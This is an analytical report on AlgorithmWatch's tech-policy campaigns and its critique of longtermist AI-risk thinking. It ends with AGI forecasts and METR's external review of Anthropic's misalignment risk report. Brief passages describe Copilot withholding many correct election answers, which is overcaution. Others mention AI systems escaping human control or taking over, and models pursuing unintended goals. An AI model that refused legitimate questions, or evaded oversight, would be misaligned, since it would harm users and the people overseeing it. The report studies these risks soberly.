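Microsoft had built the safeguard before AlgorithmWatch began its 2024 tests, and in August it made the safeguard work much better in German. AlgorithmWatch was testing the safeguard in German at the time and sharing its results with Microsoft, so it very probably contributed to the improvement, but the evidence doesn't fully support the claim "We forced their hand". OpenAI also received the findings and changed nothing. Unlike Bing, ChatGPT was not yet subject to the DSA's rules for very large services, which suggests that AlgorithmWatch's evidence has more effect when a regulator can act on it.

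It is less clear how much voters gained. When Copilot answered, 5 to 10 percent of its answers had clear inaccuracies. If the error rate would have been the same for the blocked questions, Microsoft withheld nine to nineteen answers without a clear error for every one with an error. That may be reasonable for a question about the date of an election, since official sources are easy to find, but it is harder to justify for questions about what a little-known candidate stands for.

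### The Commission's election guidelines

AlgorithmWatch also claims an effect on the Commission, stating in its annual report that the Commission's election guidelines for large platforms "cite our research" as an example of AI risks that companies must address. The Commission published the final version, *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024), on 26 April 2024, three months before the first prompt of the 2024 study, so any citation must be to the 2023 Bing Chat study. But the final guidelines do not name AlgorithmWatch in the text or the footnotes. The citation may have been in the draft, because the annual report uses the title of the Commission's February 2024 public consultation on it, *Guidelines for Providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024).

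The Commission warns in the final text that generative AI can fabricate information and mislead voters, as the 2023 study had found. But it did not adopt AlgorithmWatch's main proposal, made in response to the draft, that chatbots answer election questions only with a list of links, as a traditional search engine does. Instead, it recommended that companies base answers on reliable sources "to the extent possible" and warn users about errors. AlgorithmWatch had also advised against prescribing particular techniques such as watermarks, but the Commission recommended watermarks anyway. The two were closer on research access, as the Commission encouraged companies to give researchers tools for studying AI models.

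### What the AI Act contained

The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before the public knew much about chatbots. AlgorithmWatch and other digital rights groups made three main demands: a ban on biometric identification in public spaces, a duty to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and public registers showing where authorities use AI. The final law of June 2024 met each demand in part.

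| Demand | Commission's draft, 2021 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on biometric identification in public | Ban on live use by the police, with exceptions | Still a ban on live use by the police, with exceptions; identification from recordings allowed under conditions |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | None | Required for many high-risk systems in public services, and for credit scoring and for life and health insurance |
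| Public register | Providers register high-risk systems | Public authorities also register their use of them, but entries on policing, migration and border control stay hidden from the public |

The impact assessment was the clearest gain, because the draft had nothing like it. The European Parliament added it after a broad coalition had asked for it, so AlgorithmWatch can claim only a share of the credit. The register is weakest in policing and migration, where people affected by a system are least likely to learn about it any other way.

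Late in the AI Act negotiations, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the models behind chatbots. AlgorithmWatch argued in the title of an op-ed that generative AI must be "neither the stowaway nor the gravedigger of the AI Act", meaning that it should not escape regulation and that the dispute over it should not stop the whole law from passing. The final Act requires the makers of such models to document them and publish a summary of their training data.

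### Facial recognition in Berlin

The AI Act's exceptions for police use of biometrics apply in a member state only if it passes a law allowing them, and it may also set stricter limits than the EU does. The debate over biometrics therefore moved to the member states, and in May 2024 AlgorithmWatch asked the Bundestag for a national ban without exceptions.

In autumn 2024, the German government moved in the opposite direction by proposing a "security package" with new biometric surveillance powers. AlgorithmWatch opposed it together with the German branch of Reclaim Your Face, a European campaign against biometric surveillance. In a written statement for a parliamentary hearing in September, it argued that the powers would violate EU law, the German constitution and data protection rules, and asked the government to withdraw them.

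The Bundestag passed the package, but the bill with the biometric powers failed in October in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states. AlgorithmWatch got the result it wanted, but conservative-led states had rejected the bill because they thought it gave the police too little power. Later police bills again included biometric powers.

### The AI Omnibus and the deepfake ban

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act before most of it had started to apply. AlgorithmWatch ended up defending a law it had found too weak. The proposal also gave the organisation a chance to support a new ban on AI systems that make sexualised deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos) of people without their consent.

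AlgorithmWatch had been gathering evidence on the subject since 2025. Its *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* describes an online form where anyone can report apps, websites or accounts that offer such tools. AlgorithmWatch forwards the reports to the platforms, which have removed some of the tools, but some reappeared soon afterwards and many reports got no reply.

In April, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) set out the organisation's position on the ban in *Addition to the AI Act*. They strongly supported the ban but wanted it to cover only real people, and only systems without adequate safeguards, because no developer can guarantee that users will never get around a safeguard. They argued that someone who removes the safeguards from an open-source model and builds a "nudify" app with it should be liable, not the original developer. They also wanted a precise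 definition of consent and a duty for apps to obtain it from the people shown.

Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, the ban covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activities without consent. Providers may still sell a system that has adequate technical safeguards against these uses. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

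The exception for systems with safeguards and the limit to identifiable people match what AlgorithmWatch had asked for. That is weak evidence of influence, because Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had both proposed a ban before the April brief. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann note that the two proposals already contained some of the wording they wanted. Michael McNamara, one of the members of Parliament in charge of the file, said he was proud that "this Parliament fought for the ban". Around the turn of the year, users had also got X's chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs, and the scandal had made the subject hard to ignore.

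AlgorithmWatch mostly lost on the rest of the package. The package postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Parliament says the delay gives time to prepare the necessary standards. The delay also postpones the fundamental rights impact assessments, which apply only to high-risk systems.

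Article 6(3) of the AI Act lets a provider decide that its system is not high-risk even though it operates in a sensitive area, but the provider must then enter the system in a public EU database. Abolishing this duty, as the Commission wanted, would have let companies exempt themselves almost without trace. The final deal keeps this safeguard but requires less information, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which summarises a joint paper by AlgorithmWatch and eight other organisations, including European Digital Rights and Amnesty International.

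In the joint paper, the groups also criticise lawmakers for adding the deepfake ban at the last minute to a package presented as technical simplification, although the AI Act has its own procedure for reviewing prohibited practices. They call the harm from deepfakes "real and severe", but say that a popular ban should not distract from the weakening of other safeguards. They add that emotion recognition used against migrants remains legal.

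AlgorithmWatch can welcome a rule and dislike how it came about without contradicting itself. Still, in April it had called the ban one of the "few positive proposals" in the Omnibus, and had used the same rushed procedure to submit its own wording. Waiting for the regular review would have been more orderly, but would also have left the tools legal under the AI Act for longer.

The Omnibus also has new rules that let companies process sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The groups object because they fear that such processing will become normal. This objection involves a harder trade-off, because it is difficult to find out whether a hiring system disadvantages an ethnic minority without knowing who belongs to it, and AlgorithmWatch wants companies to find and prevent this kind of discrimination.

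### Bern

Switzerland is outside the EU, so AlgorithmWatch CH has to campaign separately there for what its colleagues seek in Brussels. It has asked for binding rules on AI and for better protection against discrimination by algorithms, including those that private companies use. On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council, the Swiss government, decided against a general AI law on the EU model. It chose instead to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and to change Swiss law mainly sector by sector, with a draft due by the end of 2026.

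The Zurich team has since worked on the content of that draft and the evidence for it. In June 2025 AlgorithmWatch CH asked the public to report cases in which automated systems may have treated them unfairly when they applied for credit, flats or jobs. A month later it published a position on the framework conditions Switzerland should set for AI. It has also extended the election research to the AI summaries that now appear above search results. In June 2026 it published an analysis of tens of thousands of Google and Bing summaries about a popular initiative to keep the Swiss population below ten million.

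## Why it puts the harms of deployed systems first

AlgorithmWatch investigates feeds and chatbots that people already use, although much of the public debate about AI concerns systems that nobody has built yet. The organisation explained why in a September 2025 position paper by Michele Loi, with Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, say that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, including those from highly powerful AI. But they object to the "outsized attention" given to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean hypothetical systems with general cognitive abilities, and to superintelligence, which would exceed humans in most domains. They think the capable models that already exist need rules more urgently.

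Loi and colleagues blame two schools of thought for the imbalance. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and calculation. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in decisions made now. Loi and colleagues criticize the strong form, in which the far future dominates, but accept the milder claim that future people matter and that we should try to leave them a decent world. Their disagreement is therefore about method, and also about money. Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism, had directed $336 million to AI safety research, according to a 2023 overview they cite.

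### Inevitability

The paper's first criticism is of technological determinism. Its main example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in January 2025 that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Loi and colleagues argue that once people assume AGI is coming, they stop asking which AI systems society wants and who should build them, and ask only how to make superintelligence share human values. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, similarly criticizes technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

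The charge fits Altman better than it fits many of the people who fear AGI most. In *The Problem* (2024), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about advanced AI for many years, expect a catastrophe *if* anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls on governments to prohibit the technology, which would make no sense if nobody could stop it. Loi and colleagues even cite an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, as an example of pessimistic determinism, although its title calls for shutting AI development down and so raises the question they accuse this camp of skipping.

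### The expected-value sum

The second charge, false precision, concerns expected value, which is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Loi and colleagues object that, by this calculation, even a 1 percent chance of affecting virtually infinite future generations outweighs anything that affects only the present.

Suppose that ten trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. A 1 percent risk of extinction then has an expected cost of

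0.01 × 10,000,000,000,000 = 100 billion lives,

or about twelve times the number of people alive today. The result is just as lopsided for small changes in the risk. If a research grant lowers it from 1 percent to 0.999 percent, the gain is 0.00001 × 10 trillion, or 100 million lives, so the grant beats a programme that is certain to save 99 million people now. In general, saving *H* people today loses to any project that lowers the risk of extinction by more than *H*/*N*, where *N* is the number of future people. For a million people today, that threshold is one in ten million.

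Nobody can tell whether a grant lowers the risk of extinction by one in ten million or raises it by as much, which is a good reason to distrust calculations of its expected value. Loi and colleagues add that expected-value theory works best with frequencies, such as those of coin flips, whereas probabilities for AGI come from asking experts for their opinions about something that has never happened.

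But concern about advanced AI does not depend on the ten trillion figure. A 1 percent chance of killing the roughly eight billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The same grant would save 80,000 of those lives in expectation. That is a large number, but a good vaccination programme could save more, so the comparison still has to include both present harms and extinction.

Several recent warnings concern dangers to people now alive. *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that a safety researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, gave that estimate for the next ten years. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said in November 2026 that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. These are personal judgements and could be badly wrong,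 but an argument against longtermism does not rebut them. To do that, AlgorithmWatch would have to say how likely it thinks the danger is, and the paper gives no estimate.

Public policy often has to rely on uncertain judgements about risk, although AlgorithmWatch could reply that any estimate would be guesswork. Uncertainty justifies a wide range of estimates, but not treating the risk as zero. In the fundamental rights impact assessment, which AlgorithmWatch campaigned for, an authority has to judge what harm a system might do before using it.

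Loi and colleagues make a judgement of this kind themselves. They describe a path to collapse in which human rights violations lead to democratic erosion, then to a failure of coordination, and finally to an inability to deal with existential threats. They call this path "comparably plausible" to AI escaping human control, and complain that longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model. They may be right, and they admit that the claim of bias needs empirical research. But they are comparing two probabilities, and no frequencies exist for either.

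### Rights and neutrality

Almost everyone agrees that human extinction would be bad, so an organisation that works to prevent it can look politically neutral. Loi and colleagues call this neutrality an illusion, because counting the lives at stake leaves out dignity and justice, and so excludes from the start moral views that are harder to put into numbers. They prefer to treat rights as what the philosopher Robert Nozick called side-constraints, limits on what anyone may do to a person regardless of the benefit to others.

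This is a strong objection to violating people's rights today for a distant benefit, but it is less helpful for deciding what to investigate. AlgorithmWatch would violate nobody's rights by moving a researcher from hiring software to the most advanced models, so side-constraints don't rule out the move. They may even count against AI companies, because a company that exposes billions of people to a small chance of death without their consent arguably wrongs them, regardless of how many people would have lived in the future.

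### What companies gain

Finally, Loi and colleagues argue that longtermism suits the AI industry. In their view, profits are safe if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't. Meanwhile, companies can look responsible by funding safety research without answering for the harm they do now. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) adds that talk of existential risk also helps companies by making their products sound powerful, attracting staff and investors, and letting executives call for regulation of extreme systems while ordinary ones escape it.

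The argument about profits leaves out a third case, in which a government believes the warnings and stops a company from training its next model. That would be expensive for the company. The benefits that Bristow and colleagues list are real, but a company can profit from a true warning.

AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism goes further and argues that AI companies deliberately draw attention to future dangers and away from present ones. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) contrasts this new method with that of American cigarette executives, who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research.

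He builds the case on public events. US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In March 2023, Elon Musk and other executives signed an open letter asking for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them then stopped developing such models. A second statement, about extinction, followed in May. In September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the statement's words in a speech and praised the voluntary rules AI companies had drawn up in the United States.

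Kayser-Bril infers the executives' motive, suggesting that they wanted to distract politicians who were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination and deepfakes. He is tentative, writing that "perhaps" the moratorium had another purpose, and that executives "more likely" saw the power of the story than agreed on it in secret. He offers no record for AI comparable to the tobacco case, where the date and place of a meeting are known. He cites only Musk's promotion of the "hyperloop" in 2013, which he says was meant to block a Californian railway.

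The events also have other explanations. The March letter asked all laboratories to stop together, and an executive can support a joint pause but think it pointless to pause alone. The warnings also came from outside the companies. Two non-profits published them: the Future of Life Institute published the letter, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures, and the Center for AI Safety published the May statement. The statement's signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google to speak about the dangers.

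Companies' actions in 2026 support both readings. In September Altman, Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei all urged a slowdown. In November ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. Later that month, however, the company accepted a setback by delaying the training of its next model over safety concerns, according to a news summary in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

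Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal AI bill comes closer to what Kayser-Bril describes, because it combined rules for the most advanced models with a clause overriding state laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026), who takes existential risk very seriously, judged the bill "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have displaced so much state law. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the clause.

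### Whether attention was diverted

The thesis does not depend on the executives' motives. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid known harms. She finds the timing of their September warnings suspicious, because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. She also mentions that AI stocks had fallen amid the warnings, which is some evidence against the idea that fear is good for business. Without a claim about motives, the thesis is about effects, and evidence can count for or against it.

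The evidence from 2023, when existential risk first received wide coverage, mostly counts against it:

- **Policy.** President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight algorithmic bias, called it "quite comprehensive".
- **Funding.** The Ford Foundation gave her organisation $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after $570,000 over five years in 2021. That is almost four times as much per year.
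- **Public interest.** Google searches for well-known critics of present harms generally held steady or rose, and several of these critics gained followers on Twitter faster than before. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by about 0.3, after allowing for interest in AI generally. Searches for copyright fell by about 0.3, but most of those have little to do with AI.

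The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is an exception. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, rights and fairness.

None of this is conclusive. Foundations may have decided on their grants before the warnings spread, and some other event could have affected both kinds of searches. Nobody knows how much attention present harms would have received without the warnings. The data are also mostly American and stop at the end of 2023, so there could still be a slower effect or one in Brussels.

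The AI Act is the obvious test in Brussels. The EU adopted it a year after the extinction statement, with the fundamental rights impact assessment included, so politicians who had heard the warnings still passed rules about present harms. The rules might have been stricter without the warnings, but Kayser-Bril does not show this. He writes that von der Leyen pushed to weaken much of the Act "a few months" after her speech, but if he means the AI Omnibus, the gap was 26 months.

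The Omnibus fits the thesis poorly. It postponed the high-risk duties, but the Commission justified the delay on grounds of competitiveness and simpler rules. This is the traditional business argument that regulation costs too much, and a politician can accept it without considering extinction. Years of frightening talk may still have reduced objections to the delay by making hiring software look trivial. To show this, AlgorithmWatch would need evidence such as statements from lawmakers that frontier risks made them care less about the high-risk rules.

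### How hypothetical is AGI?

When the position paper appeared, few people would have disputed AlgorithmWatch's description of AGI as hypothetical. AGI is still hypothetical, but some forecasters now expect something like it very soon.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", revised its forecast dates in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The Forecasting Research Institute had surveyed a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction, in April and May (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

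| Forecaster | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that replaces the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Experts on the panel | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
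| Superforecasters on the panel | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |

The panel's question was strictly whether most of its own members would agree that such a system exists, but the milestones are broadly similar, and the two groups are still about two decades apart.

Both sets of dates have weaknesses. Lifland and colleagues relied most on an estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. The estimate came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, which would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. The forecasters calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this below 4 percent. They wrote the update quickly and say it may contain errors. Their dates had also moved in the spring, when AI Futures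 Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The panel has the opposite problem, since it answered before METR published that estimate and one of its shorter-term forecasts already looks too slow. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR reported a model that had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on this measure on 8 May, while the survey was still open. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the panel, found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI executives' warnings.

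These checks weaken the paper's complaint about false precision, at least for forecasts of what AI can do, though nobody can grade a probability of extinction this way. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events and found that measured progress was about 65 percent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75 percent.

AlgorithmWatch does not have to choose between the two groups. The panel's experts give AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2039. Together, these forecasts imply about a one in five chance within 13 years. More than six years separate the Commission's first draft from the new starting date for companies' duties on high-risk systems, so lawmakers who wait until AGI is no longer hypothetical would probably be late. However, the forecasts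 concern ability and do not show that such systems would be dangerous.

### Rights, participation and evidence

AlgorithmWatch's alternative to longtermism is what Loi and colleagues call a "rights-first, participatory, and evidence-led" approach. It starts from imbalances of power between companies, governments and the people affected. In practice, it means developing methods for fundamental rights impact assessments that include many points of view, testing chatbots in local settings such as state elections, and reporting on data centres, discrimination and the people who train AI. Loi and colleagues are willing to borrow forecasting and other quantitative methods, provided that using them does not mean neglecting justice and autonomy. They also want "robust guardrails for the uncertain future", but do not say what these would be.

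AlgorithmWatch could defend its focus on deployed systems more simply, as a division of labour. It is small and has experience with systems that outsiders can test, while other organisations with more money work on catastrophic risks. This argument doesn't depend on any view about longtermism or the motives of executives. It would justify AlgorithmWatch's own work, but not a claim that others should pay less attention to advanced AI.

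Loi and colleagues are also more pessimistic about cooperation than they need to be. They write that genuine dialogue is impossible as long as longtermist methods dominate. Bristow and colleagues find that the two camps already support many of the same policies, citing open letters on including general-purpose AI in the AI Act and on restricting non-consensual deepfakes. AlgorithmWatch has campaigned on both subjects.

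Evidence from outsiders can be useful for frontier risks too. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The reviewers checked whether a company's evidence supported its claim about existing models, which is more like an algorithm audit than a sum over future generations.

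The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The team's first results appeared in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors. The forecasts for 2027 therefore depend heavily on an estimate that other researchers cannot fully check. METR also needs Anthropic's permission to work there, much as researchers studying Instagram once needed Facebook's. AlgorithmWatch has campaigned for years to replace that kind of permission with a legal right.
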